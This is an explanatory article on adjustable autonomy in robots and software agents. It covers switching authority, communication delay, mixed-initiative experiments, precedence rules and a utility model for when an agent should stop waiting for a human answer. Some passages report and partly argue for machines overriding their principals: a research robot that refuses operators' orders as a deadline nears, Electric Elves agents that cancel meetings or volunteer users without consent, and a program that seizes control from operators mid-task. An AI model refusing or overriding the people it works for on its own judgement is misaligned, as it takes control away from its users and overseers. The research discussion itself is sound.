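# Who may change an autonomous system's autonomy level, and how communication delay affects the answer

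## What an autonomy level is and what it means to change one

Many robots and software agents can run at more than one level of independence from the people responsible for them. For example, the operator of a remote inspection robot can drive it with a joystick, watching through its camera and correcting every turn, or can give it a destination and let its software choose the route and steer. The operator may switch between these modes with a button on the console, or the software may take over the steering automatically when the radio signal weakens. Deciding who or what should have the right to switch modes is harder when the operator is far away, because a command to switch takes time to arrive and sometimes does not arrive at all.

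The two modes differ in autonomy level, which is how much a system may decide and do on a given task at a given time without a human decision. The authority to change the level is the right to raise or lower it, which is separate from the ability to do the task. For example, an operator may have the right to take back the joystick even if they drive badly, while a robot that navigates well may have no right to start until someone tells it to.

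### What a level measures

Engineers usually describe autonomy levels as a scale. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) gives one that runs from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot from a distance, to full autonomy. Its method starts with the designer listing the tasks and deciding which parts the robot can and will perform. The designer then gives the human some means of influencing the robot.

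Other scales define their levels by who decides. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, grades farm robots on a ten-point scale based on work by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 1 a human does everything. At level 4 the robot suggests an action, but the human can choose another. At level 6 the robot acts on its own decision unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the robot decides and acts alone.

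A scale like this grades permission more than skill. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that the levels defined by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied human supervision of machines, take the robot's capability as given and specify who may start, stop or intervene in its behaviour. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is how well a system can look after itself in a task, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside direction while doing the task. They describe drone development as a move from the first to the second. Engineers first had to make the aircraft fly stably and follow waypoints, and only then had to decide what they were willing to let it do on its own. Changing an autonomy level, in the sense used here, changes the robot's self-directedness but not its capability.

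A single number is still a simplification. In its second mode, the inspection robot steers itself but does not choose where to go. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues) lists four things that "level" can refer to: how complex the commands are that the system executes, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, under what circumstances it will override manual control, and how long it operates autonomously. In the paper's example of an uncrewed rover, a command to find evidence of layering in a rock demands more autonomy than a command to drive ten metres straight ahead, and running for a year demands more than running for a day. A system can be high on one measure and low on another, since a rover might run alone for months while executing nothing more complicated than short drives.

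The complaint has persisted. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* lists the scale of Beer and colleagues among those that reduce autonomy to a single dimension, the amount of human involvement. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: the robot's own abilities, the kind of advice the AI can give, how much of the workflow runs without someone constantly attending to it, and which people choose the goals, approve risky actions, can overrule the system and answer for the outcome. One label is enough for a robot with two modes, but for anything more complex, a statement that "the level went up" is incomplete unless it names the function that changed. Dorais and colleagues describe a crew member who takes over only a rover's camera while the rover continues its journey, which lowers the autonomy level of that subsystem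 alone.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers developed the idea of changing the level during operation in the late 1990s, much of it in work for NASA. Before then, designers typically fixed a system's level in advance or let the user choose only between automatic and manual. Dorais and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and Johnson Space Center used the term "adjustable autonomy" for a system's ability to move among many levels while it runs.

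Their case rested partly on crew time. Their example was a timetable for a crew of eight spending 600 days on the surface of Mars, which gave each person one hour a day to monitor, inspect, calibrate, maintain and repair every system on the base. At the time, dozens of people worked around the clock during a space shuttle flight just to monitor its systems. In a 90-day closed test at Johnson, four crew members each spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even though they had constant support from the ground and only a small subset of the systems a Mars base would need. The machines on the base would therefore have to run themselves most of the time.

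But they could not run themselves all the time. Nobody could predict what a crew would meet on Mars, some equipment needed manual sampling and repair, and no rover of the period could carry out an order to go out for ten days, find interesting soil and come back safely. Dorais and colleagues also argued for keeping people involved because a system that can call on a human for help is simpler to build than one that must handle every situation alone.

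The TRACLabs group at Johnson Space Center implemented the idea in working software. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes a robot arm that maintains a mock experiment bay by unbolting a cover, swapping a battery, tightening bolts and lifting out crystals for a human expert to judge. Each basic action has its own autonomy level, which the user sets at the start and can change at any time. At the default, semi-autonomous level, the software prompts the user before each action to choose whether the robot or the human should do it. The user can also take over everything by teleoperation or give the robot all the remaining work. The software does not offer this choice for removing the protective blanket over the bay, which a human must always do because the arm is not dexterous enough.

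Researchers on software agents were working on the same problem. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes it as delegation from a client to a contractor, the agent that takes on the task. The client sets how much it delegates, and the contractor may then narrow or widen what it received. Falcone and Castelfranchi presented the paper at a March 1999 symposium at Stanford University on agents with adjustable autonomy.

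### Four rights inside the word "control"

Control over the autonomy level consists of four rights that a designer can assign separately: the rights to propose a change, approve it, carry it out and veto it. In the Johnson experiment, the software prompts the user to choose a mode before each action and then puts that mode into effect, so it would be misleading to credit a change to the software or the user alone.

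Approval and veto differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If a change needs approval, the level stays as it is, but if the human holds only a veto, the change goes ahead. This difference hardly matters when the operator is in the next room, but it can determine whether the operator has any say when the operator is on Earth and the robot is on Mars. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to make the round trip, by the figure that Dorais and colleagues use. At that distance, a rover that announces a change and allows half an hour for objections has given Earth no veto, because any objection would arrive at least ten minutes after the change.

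The party that receives a task must be in a state to do it, so changing an autonomy level involves more than setting a variable. Kortenkamp and colleagues found that the change is awkward when a human hands work back to the robot, because the robot cannot know in advance what state the human will leave things in. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's plan treats as secure or, more often, may have put a tool down at a slightly different angle. They addressed this with a routine that looks for an object again if its recorded position is old or if an operation on it has just failed.

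Raising the autonomy level moves decisions from the human to the machine, and lowering it moves them back. A robot that stops and asks for help when something looks abnormal, as the Johnson arm was meant to do, lowers its own level. A rover that refuses a command that would tip it over briefly raises its level. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent should do less on its own than the client expected if it lacks the competence, knowledge or right conditions, and it may do more if it sees a better way to serve the client. They also saw a risk in doing more, which is that an agent more capable of choosing for itself is more likely to deliver something other than what the client asked for.

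A rule that lets a machine lower its own autonomy level at any time but never raise it works only if someone is there to take over. If the inspection robot drops back to joystick mode while its operator is away from the desk or the link is down, nobody is steering it.

### Three arrangements and their disputed names

If we ignore the finer rights and consider only who may switch the level, there are three arrangements. In human-initiated change, only the human may switch, so the inspection robot starts and stops driving itself when the operator tells it to. In machine-initiated change, the system switches by a rule or a calculation, for instance by taking over the steering when signal strength drops below a threshold. In mixed-initiative change, either may switch, and the designer needs a further rule for when the robot takes the steering and the operator immediately takes it back.

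Human switching and machine switching each have a weakness. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on people working with groups of robots, observes that human switching takes up an operator's time just when the operator may be overloaded, and that a late decision can lower the performance of the whole mission. Machine switching spares the operator that work, but if the machine misjudges the moment, people face sudden changes that are inappropriate or annoying. Experimenters have since compared the arrangements directly.

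The literature has no settled vocabulary for changes in autonomy level. Dorais and colleagues call a system adjustable whether the user, another system or the system itself changes the level. Johnson and colleagues treat "adaptive", "sliding" and "adjustable" autonomy as one concept, in which either the human or the robot may start the change. Goodrich and colleagues list "sliding" and "adjustable" as names for autonomy on a scale. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024), which covers robots that combine a moving base with an arm, reserves "adjustable" for human switching and "sliding" for machine switching. Hussein and colleagues also use "adjustable" for human switching, but call machine switching "adaptive".

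| | Only the human switches | Only the machine switches | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorais and colleagues | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable |
| Johnson and colleagues | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable |
| Hussein and colleagues | adjustable | adaptive | mixed-initiative |
| Contreras and colleagues | adjustable, or human-initiative | sliding, or AI-initiative | mixed-initiative, or full variable autonomy |

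The term "mixed-initiative" is also ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues trace it to a separate research community, where it means that each party contributes to the task whatever it does best. A team can share work in this sense without the machine having any right to change its own level. A reader who meets a claim that "adjustable autonomy improves performance" therefore has to look up who could change the level to know what the claim means.

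### Where delay comes from

Delay reaches the switch by three routes, and they differ greatly in size and in how well anyone can foresee them.

Signal travel is the most predictable source of delay. The round-trip delay is the time a signal takes to reach the other party and an immediate reply takes to return. Between Earth and Mars, it can reach 40 minutes. Dorais and colleagues judged this too long for driving a rover from Earth on lengthy missions, though a crew member on Mars could drive the same rover manually. The sensible autonomy level therefore depends on where the human is, even when the robot and terrain are the same.

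Lost contact is the second source. Roughly every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and mission controllers stop sending commands for about two weeks, an interruption scheduled long in advance. A ground robot that drives behind a thick concrete wall can lose its link without warning, either for a few seconds or permanently.

The third is the human, whose response delay is the time they take to notice, decide and answer, not counting signal travel. An attentive operator at a console may need a few seconds. The Mars timetable sets aside eight hours of each day for sleeping and dressing, so a question that only one crew member can answer might wait all night, even though the signal crosses the base almost instantly. According to Hussein and colleagues, a robot swarm's decision cycle is normally orders of magnitude shorter than that of the person supervising it.

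A rover that sends a question when it is farthest from Earth waits 100 minutes for a reply if its controllers need an hour to agree on one. Contreras and colleagues reviewed 38 papers published between 2018 and mid-2024 and found that builders of mobile manipulators often ignored communication delays or did not measure them. Operators in Japan preparing to send a robot into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had told the same researchers that their work was demanding partly because of such delays. The researchers propose that the robot run on its onboard software when it detects high latency and return to manual driving when latency is low.

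Under that proposal, the machine must initiate the change, because a human's command to switch would travel over the same slow link. A human-initiated change requires a message to get through every time. A mixed arrangement lasts only while both the human and the machine can change the level. When contact drops, only the machine can initiate a change until contact returns.

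## Switching by the operator, by the machine or by both

Every arrangement for changing an autonomy level is a loop in which a person or machine observes how the task is going, a judgement or rule triggers a switch, and someone may then be able to reverse it. Observing matters as much as switching, because if only the operator may change the level, the operator must also notice when it needs changing.

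### The operator holds the switch

*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a laptop interface from which one person can run two small wheeled robots. The operator picks one of five modes, including a dormant one. In the most independent mode, the robot wanders and maps its surroundings without accepting guidance. In goal-biased mode, the operator drags icons onto a map to mark places to seek or avoid, and the software counts these as votes alongside its own when it chooses where to go. In waypoint mode, the operator lays out a route. In joystick mode, the operator steers while the software resists moves it rates as risky.

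The operator watches the map, camera picture and sonar readings, and selects another mode when it seems to suit the situation better. The robots cannot change mode themselves, so only the operator can reverse the choice. The interface helps somewhat by keeping a simple queue of robots that need attention. Goodrich and colleagues planned to extend it to identify robots that had finished their task, gone dormant or got stuck.

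Goodrich and colleagues separate the right to start automation from the right to end it. An operator who sends a robot to a waypoint starts the automation, which ends by itself when the robot arrives. A robot that wanders and builds a map continues until the operator stops it, and this works only if the operator can easily tell when something has gone wrong. They recommend automation with a limited task and a clear end for operators whose attention is elsewhere.

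The paper describes a design and a plan for testing it, but reports no results. In the first test, volunteers were to steer a robot around the top floor of a building while repeatedly subtracting seven, starting from 3653. The arithmetic was meant to draw their attention away from the robot, because the design depends on how long a robot can go without attention.

Some recent systems also let the operator take over. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025), a worker types which parts to remove from an electric-car battery, and language models turn the request into a sequence of steps for two robot arms. Before the arms move, another language model checks the order of the steps, and a conventional program rejects any parts not in the scene. The operator can edit the plan or take control at any time. The main evaluation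 compared language-model planners on 200 real scenes, so it does not show whether a different switching arrangement would have worked better.

### A robot team that can call on a person

One person cannot watch several robots closely enough to catch every problem, so Sellner, Heger and colleagues built a robot team that can ask for help. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* describes how three robots assemble a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carries the cameras, a crane holds each connector still, and a robot with an arm pushes in the beam. The connectors stand on casters to roughly imitate conditions in space, and they roll away unless braced. Without human help, the team took 7.3 minutes on average to build one side and succeeded three times out of four.

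Nearly every task has two parts, doing it and checking it, which the software can assign separately. When the arm pushes a beam into a connector, the final clearance is about equal to the error in the camera readings, so a person watching the video is often better at judging whether the beam is in. When the camera robot loses sight of a marker, a person is better at guessing where to look, but the software is better at recognising that the marker is in view. An operator who takes over the search therefore moves only the camera, while the software still controls the robot's base and determines when the search has succeeded.

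Sellner and colleagues tested two versions of this approach, which they call sliding autonomy. In the system-initiative version, the operator may step in only when the robots request help. In the mixed-initiative version, the operator may also step in without a request.

The software decides whether to ask by comparing how long the task should take if the robots make the next attempt with how long it should take if the person does. For a robot attempt with probability *p* of success, the estimate is:

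expected time = *p* × time of a success + (1 − *p*) × (time of a failure + expected time from then on)

After a failure, the software compares the two parties again and uses the shorter estimate for the remaining time. The probabilities and times come from records of earlier attempts. These are grouped by the number of preceding failures, because a robot that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

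Suppose that an operator always finishes a task in 100 seconds. The robot takes 40 seconds to succeed or 80 seconds to fail, and its chance of success is 75% on the first attempt and 50% on the second. If the robot goes first and the operator takes over after a failure, the expected time is 75 seconds, so the robot tries. If it fails, a second attempt on the same terms would take 110 seconds on average, longer than the operator would need, so the software asks for help.

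This loop's weak point is handing control back to the robots. If an operator tries to return a task, the software repeats its calculation, very probably gets the same answer and assigns the task to the operator again. Sellner and colleagues considered letting the operator force the robots to make the next attempt. They also found that people rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the software requests it back when a human attempt takes much longer than usual. The calculation does not account for how busy the operator is, and the robots may have to wait if they request help with several tasks at once.

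The experiment had only two operators, both members of the project. The researchers had hoped to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than the experts. Each operator completed 48 trials, and the robots completed another 24 alone. Mean times ranged from 729 to 911 seconds per side under full remote control and from 437 to 492 seconds in the modes with some autonomy. The success rate generally rose with human involvement, from 75% for the robots alone to an average of 96% under remote control.

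The experiment provides weaker evidence about which sliding version is better, because the two versions differed in how much attention the operator paid as well as in who could start a change. In the system-initiative trials, the operators worked on another task with their screens off until the robots asked for help. In the mixed-initiative trials, they watched constantly and were told to step in whenever they could be faster. One operator was slightly slower in the mixed version, perhaps from stepping in when the robots were more efficient, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the system-initiative version, the same operator's success rate was no higher than that of the robots alone, which may be because robots can ask for help only with failures they detect.

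*Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) describes a framework in which the robot asks for help when a measure of its confidence drops, and a supervisor may also intervene without being asked. The supervisor may be needed when the robot does not detect a problem, as when a laser scanner fails to register a transparent obstacle. The robot carries out every task itself, and the supervisor helps by approving, rejecting or editing its decisions. In a test with software that assembles jigsaw puzzles, the framework did better than the software alone and better than a version in which the person helped only on request. This result supports letting people intervene uninvited, at least on tasks where they can see mistakes that the software misses.

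### A switcher that measures progress

A machine can also take control from someone who has not asked for relief. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) built a program that does this and compared it with switching by the operator. In one of their robot's two modes, the operator drives with a joypad. In the other, the operator clicks a destination on a map and the robot drives there. The operator can switch modes with a button, and the program can also switch them in either direction.

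To estimate how well the robot should be doing, the program uses a route planner, which Chiou and colleagues call the expert. The planner runs in the background whether the operator or the robot is driving. It uses the robot's position, its destination and a map of the building to calculate the forward speed the robot should have on the best route. The planner has no data on obstacles missing from the map, so this speed is an optimistic standard.

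The program then subtracts the robot's actual speed from the ideal speed to get an error. Reacting to every brief hesitation would be disruptive, so it keeps a running average, updated as follows:

new average = 0.06 × current error + 0.94 × previous average

The program treats 0.1 metres per second as the largest possible error, because the robot's acceleration limits prevent a bigger change of speed at any one time. If a robot that was keeping pace suddenly stops, the average passes 0.07 metres per second after 20 updates.

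Chiou and colleagues derived the figure of 0.07 from human behaviour. They replayed drives from an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch, and searched for the settings that best matched the times when those operators had changed mode. Their first program switched whenever the average error exceeded 0.07. In a small pilot test, it switched far too often and interfered with the operators.

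The new program replaces the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to another. For example, an average error of 0.07 counts as mostly medium and slightly large, which is not enough for a switch. The program changes the mode only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, since a driver who is backing up is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

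After every switch, the program restarts the running average and cannot switch again for a couple of seconds. This lockout does not apply to the operator, who can reverse the program's decision immediately. An alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message alert the operator to a switch.

The design assumes that the operator is willing to give up or accept control when the program decides, and that whoever receives control can fix the problem.

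### Results in simulation and with a real robot

Chiou and colleagues first tested the program in a simulated arena. Operators drove a robot from one end to the other and back, as fast as they could without collisions. In one area, artificial noise in the laser readings made the robot worse at driving itself. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes showed the same object, which made it hard to keep driving.

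Sixteen people tried the mixed-initiative version and a machine-initiated version in which they could not change the mode. Chiou and colleagues compared the results with those from seven months earlier, when the same people had completed the course with a human-initiated version.

The second experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and for toys that represented living and dead victims. After each area, they marked what they had found on a paper floor plan. Each person did one trial with human-initiated switching, one with mixed-initiative switching and one with the joypad only, in varying order. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces disturbed the laser. Weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed commands and video in every mode, so the experiment does not show which arrangement copes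 best with delay.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Mean completion time | Mean switches per trial | Mean workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator | 418.5 s | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Machine | 392.3 s | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Both | 374.2 s | 13.6 | 33.2 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator | 327.9 s | 9.08 | 25.9 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Both | 349.5 s | 15.08 | 29.9 |
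| Real robot, 12 people | Neither (joypad only) | 366.3 s | none | 38.9 |

In simulation, completion times were shortest with mixed-initiative switching and longest with human-initiated switching, and all the differences were statistically significant. People also reported less work when the machine could switch levels. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

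Practice may explain part of this improvement, because everyone had used the human-initiated version first, on an identical course. Chiou and colleagues warn that learning could have affected the results, and suggest that it may also explain why the mixed version beat the machine-initiated one, since these operators had already learned when to switch. They see stronger evidence for the program in the machine-initiated trials, where operators could not change the level themselves and so could not benefit from skill at switching. But these operators might still have driven faster because they knew the course.

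In the simulated mixed trials, the program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and it made none for four of the sixteen people. In the machine-initiated trials, about three switches produced faster times than operators had achieved with ten, which suggests that many of the operators' own switches did not make them faster. People who switched often in the human-initiated trials also tended to do so in the mixed trials, which Chiou and colleagues take as a sign that personality plays a part.

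With the real robot, human-initiated switching had the shortest average time and was significantly faster than the joypad alone. The mixed version fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment had twelve participants, too few to establish that the mixed version was worse than human-initiated switching, but the results show no sign of the advantage seen in simulation. There were no machine-initiated trials, so the experiment cannot show how the program would have performed if operators could not overrule it.

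### The conflict over control

Chiou and colleagues blame the result on a conflict over control. The program judged operators by their progress towards the destination on the map, the centre of a room, but the operators sometimes had other aims. Some drove closer to a hazard sign to read the letters or to see it in better light. Others were carefully steering past the box in the doorway. The program could not distinguish these activities from poor driving by its measure of error, so it switched to autonomous mode. The operator, who had not finished, then switched back to joypad control.

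Letting the program share the switching led operators to switch more often, which fits this account. In the mixed trials, the program made an average of 3.42 of the 15.08 switches and the operators made about 11.7. When only the operators could switch, they averaged 9.08.

Trials in which the program switched more often also took longer. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict may have slowed people down, but also that the program may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling. Participants said they generally trusted the program and some of its switches made sense, but many felt it stopped them from driving freely. Some thought it was unnecessary because they could easily switch by themselves.

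The lockout did not prevent the conflict because it lasted only a couple of seconds, and an operator might need several more to inspect a sign or pass through a narrow gap. A longer lockout would give the operator time to finish, but would also delay the program's help if the operator became distracted.

A program with more information about the situation could avoid some unwanted switches, as the existing rule about reversing already does for one manoeuvre. Chiou and colleagues suggest that future versions check whether the operator is tired or busy and predict where the operator wants to go, so that a detour to a sign counts as a new destination. They also propose that the program explain its reasons and negotiate. For example, an operator could refuse to give up control halfway through a manoeuvre, while the program could insist in a critical situation. The designer still needs a rule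 for who gets control if both insist.

### Precedence rules

A precedence rule sets in advance whose request counts when the human and the machine disagree. *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2021) used one on a powered wheelchair with three autonomy levels. At the lowest level, the rider's joystick controls the chair directly. At the middle level, the chair blocks commands that would cause a collision. At the highest, it gives equal weight to the rider's commands and those of its own obstacle-avoiding planner.

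Riders could ask aloud for a higher or lower level at any time, and an experimenter made the change. The chair also raised the level automatically after spending more than three seconds within 65 centimetres of an obstacle, and lowered it after more than three seconds beyond 75 centimetres. The gap between the two distances and the three-second wait help stop the chair from switching back and forth between levels when it stays at about the same distance from a wall. If the rider's requested level differed from the one the chair selected, the rider's was always used.

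Sixteen people without motor impairments drove the chair through obstacle courses while doing a second task on a tablet. Together, the riders and the chair requested 1,044 changes of autonomy level, about 11 per trial. Every trial used the same precedence rule, so the study cannot show whether giving the human precedence reduces conflict.

Miller and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, to predict from the recordings whether the level was about to go up, go down or stay the same. The best classifier using only the rider's commands reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 45.9% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 85.4% when the classifiers used measures of the difference between the rider's commands and the planner's. Disagreement between the rider and the planner is therefore a useful sign that a change may be due, but it does not show which of them is right.

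A rule giving the human precedence would probably have changed little in Chiou and colleagues' study. Operators could already reverse any switch by pressing a button, but nothing stopped the program from taking control again a few seconds later. To end such conflicts, a precedence rule must also specify how long the operator's choice lasts. For example, after an operator takes back control, the program might have to wait until the operator sets a new destination or stops giving commands before it can switch again.

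The joystick mode of Goodrich and colleagues' robots settles disagreements over individual movements differently. The software at first prevents the operator from driving into an obstacle, but allows it if the operator persists for long enough. This protects against a careless push of the joystick and leaves the final decision with the operator. However, overriding the software takes time, which is a drawback if the operator is right and the situation is urgent.

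### Who should have final authority

Aviation researchers have disagreed about whether the human should always be able to overrule the machine. Charles Billings, who wrote about cockpit automation, held that the human must be in command. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, and it is hard to hold someone responsible for an aircraft that can override their commands.

Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that the machine should have authority when the human has no time to act, and used the rejected take-off as an example. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must brake or take off. Above a certain speed, there is not enough runway left to stop. The pilot has time to decide if the engine fails well below that speed, but if it fails just below, the aircraft may pass the limit while the pilot is still working out what has happened. Requiring the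 pilot to approve automatic braking does not solve this, because approval also takes time.

On this view, authority should depend on the situation. Goodrich and colleagues cite Inagaki's 1995 work for this idea, called "situation-adaptive autonomy".

Billings's argument about responsibility conflicts with Inagaki's argument about time mainly when a human cannot respond soon enough. Requiring human command can then mean that nobody decides in time. But giving the machine authority is safe only if its sensors are reliable. A false alarm just below the speed limit for aborting takeoff could make a healthy aircraft brake hard near the end of the runway.

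The machine also has to be working towards the right goal. On a runway, the pilot's goal, either to stop safely or to get safely into the air, is rarely in doubt. In the building used by Chiou and colleagues, an operator's goal changed whenever they decided to look at a sign, and the program had no way to detect the change. The case for machine authority is therefore stronger for braking an aircraft than for taking over a search robot, even if the time available were the same.

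In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested how people respond when a robot refuses orders because time is running out. In four-minute runs, ten students solved multiplication problems, which stood in for measurements of rocks on another planet, and directed a simulated robot to a place from which it could transmit the results. A run failed if the robot had not transmitted anything by the end.

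In one mode, the robot acted only on orders. In the other, obeying orders had a fixed priority, while finding a place to transmit and sending the data gained priority over time. After 150 seconds, the robot began looking for a transmission point if it was not already at one. After 195 seconds, it began transmitting if the student had not already told it to. It refused orders that interfered with these tasks and explained why.

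With the more independent robot, students transmitted successfully in an average of 2.6 of their three runs, compared with 0.8 when the robot only followed commands. They also gave fewer commands, 54.4 instead of 79.9. They completed the same number of multiplication problems in both modes and got slightly more right with the independent robot, although that difference could have been due to chance.

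Nine of the ten students gave the independent robot an order that it refused. Yet they rated the two versions about equally disobedient, and the independent one more helpful and more like a team member. The experiment does not separate the refusals from the robot's other independent actions, so the students may have liked the help and only tolerated the disobedience. Schermerhorn and Scheutz also set the robot's deadlines to suit the task, and left it to future work to study how people would react to a robot whose independent decisions harmed the team.

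## Deciding whether to wait for a human answer

A machine that requests a decision from a person needs a plan in case no answer comes. Sellner and colleagues' assembly robots could compare how long they and the operator would take because an operator was always available. Outside a laboratory, the person may be driving, in a meeting or asleep, and the machine may be unable to detect whether they have seen the request.

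*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how this problem arose in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. It asked the user questions through a dialog box on their workstation or a message to a handheld device.

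Friday most often had to decide whether the user would get to a meeting on time. If not, Friday could postpone the meeting and notify the other people's agents. The user normally knew the answer better than Friday, which had to guess from clues such as the user's location. But frequent questions annoyed users, and they did not always reply.

### Why a fixed time-out failed

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers which action to take and whether to ask before taking it. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. When an absent user did not reply, other people would arrive at the meeting room and waste time waiting for word from the user's agent.

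The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user did not answer within five minutes. This helped, but it did not make the agents better at deciding, and new failures appeared when the system began running around the clock. After one time-out, Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

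Some failures had other causes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few training examples. Another agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else.

A five-minute limit also stays the same whatever is at stake. Five minutes is a long time to keep a roomful of people waiting over a routine matter, but a short time to wait before cancelling an important meeting, especially if the user is away from their desk and usually takes an hour to answer.

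Earlier methods mostly treated the problem as a single choice between acting and asking, and assumed that people answer promptly. For example, Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut weighed the chance that its user wanted an action against the harm of an unwanted one, but had no procedure for an unanswered question. Scerri and colleagues proposed that the machine instead plan a sequence of steps, each of which either gives the decision to someone or changes the team's arrangements to allow more time. The machine follows the sequence until whoever has the decision makes it.

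They call this sequence a transfer-of-control strategy and write it in shorthand. H(5)A, for example, means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". This strategy led to the cancelled research meeting. It can work well when the agent's judgement is nearly as good as the user's, but Friday used it for every decision it had learned to ask about.

### What each plan is worth

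The model compares strategies by their expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome after subtracting the costs. It uses four quantities.

The quality of a decision is its expected value, which depends on how likely the decision is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The human's decision has quality *H*(*t*) at time *t*, and the machine's has quality *M*(*t*). Either can change over time, for instance when new information arrives.

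Response probability describes when a human is likely to answer. The function *p*(*t*) gives the probability of an answer around time *t*, and *S*(*t*) gives the probability that no answer has come by then.

Waiting cost, *W*(*t*), is the total harm from having no decision until time *t*, such as the time people waste in a meeting room. It never falls as time passes, and it stops rising after a deadline.

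The fourth quantity applies to an action that gives the team more time, such as postponing the meeting. The action has a downside, but it moves the team back to an earlier point on the waiting-cost curve.

If the machine acts at once, the expected utility is simply the quality of its decision minus any cost already due:

acting at once = *M*(0) − *W*(0)

If it asks and waits for as long as necessary, it gets the human's better decision but pays for the wait. The formula takes the value of an answer at each possible time, weights it by the probability of an answer then, and adds up the results:

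asking and waiting = ∫₀^∞ *p*(*t*) × [*H*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

A machine can also ask but take the decision back at time *T* if no answer has come. There are then two possible outcomes, an answer before *T* or a machine decision at *T*:

asking, then taking back = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*H*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*M*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

These formulas assume that the machine can decide instantly. In the third, the machine can take the decision back, so it can ask a decision maker who is excellent but often unavailable. Without that option, asking such a person might be too risky.

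### When to stop waiting

A machine that has waited for an hour cannot recover the cost of that hour by giving up. It should therefore compare only what lies ahead, namely the cost of waiting longer and the benefit of getting the human's decision instead of its own. Scerri and colleagues' Lemma 1 puts this as a condition. A strategy that eventually returns the decision to the machine is better than one that leaves it with the human if, at some time *t* before the deadline,

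expected further waiting cost from *t* onwards > *H*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)

The expected cost on the left covers only cases where the human has not answered by *t*. The condition is easier to meet if the cost of waiting rises quickly, if the human is unlikely to answer soon, or if the machine's judgement is almost as good as the human's.

Lemma 1 implies that a machine that was right to ask a human should wait indefinitely if the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes. Under these conditions, the expected remaining wait and the expected remaining loss stay the same however long the machine has already waited. If the human's decision was worth that expected loss when the machine asked, it is still worth waiting for.

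The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Scerri and colleagues. The human's decision is worth 10, the machine's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.1. The human has the same chance of answering in every minute and takes five minutes on average. Signals travel instantly, and there is no deadline after which the loss from waiting stops growing.

Asking and waiting is worth 9.5, after subtracting an average of 0.5 for the delay, compared with 6 for acting at once. After an hour without an answer, the expected remaining wait is still five minutes, which subtracts another 0.5, but the human's decision is worth 4 more than the machine's own. A five-minute time-out would reduce the value of asking to about 8.2, because there is a 37% chance that the human will not have answered by then. Longer time-outs reduce the value less, but none is better than waiting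 for the answer.

A time-out can help if each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last. Suppose the total loss is 0.01 times the square of the minutes waited. Asking is still worth about 9.5, because most answers come quickly. But after 40 minutes of silence, another minute adds about 0.8 to the loss, and the one-in-five chance of gaining 4 is worth only 0.8, so the machine should make the decision itself. With a mean response time of five minutes, a wait that long happens only about once in 3,000 requests.

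### Adding a signal delay

Scerri and colleagues' model has no separate term for signal travel, but one is easy to add. The response probability is zero until the round-trip delay has passed, because no answer can arrive sooner. After that, it depends on how long the human takes to answer.

With a steady cost of 0.1 a minute, a round trip of *d* minutes makes asking worth:

10 − 0.1 × (*d* + 5)

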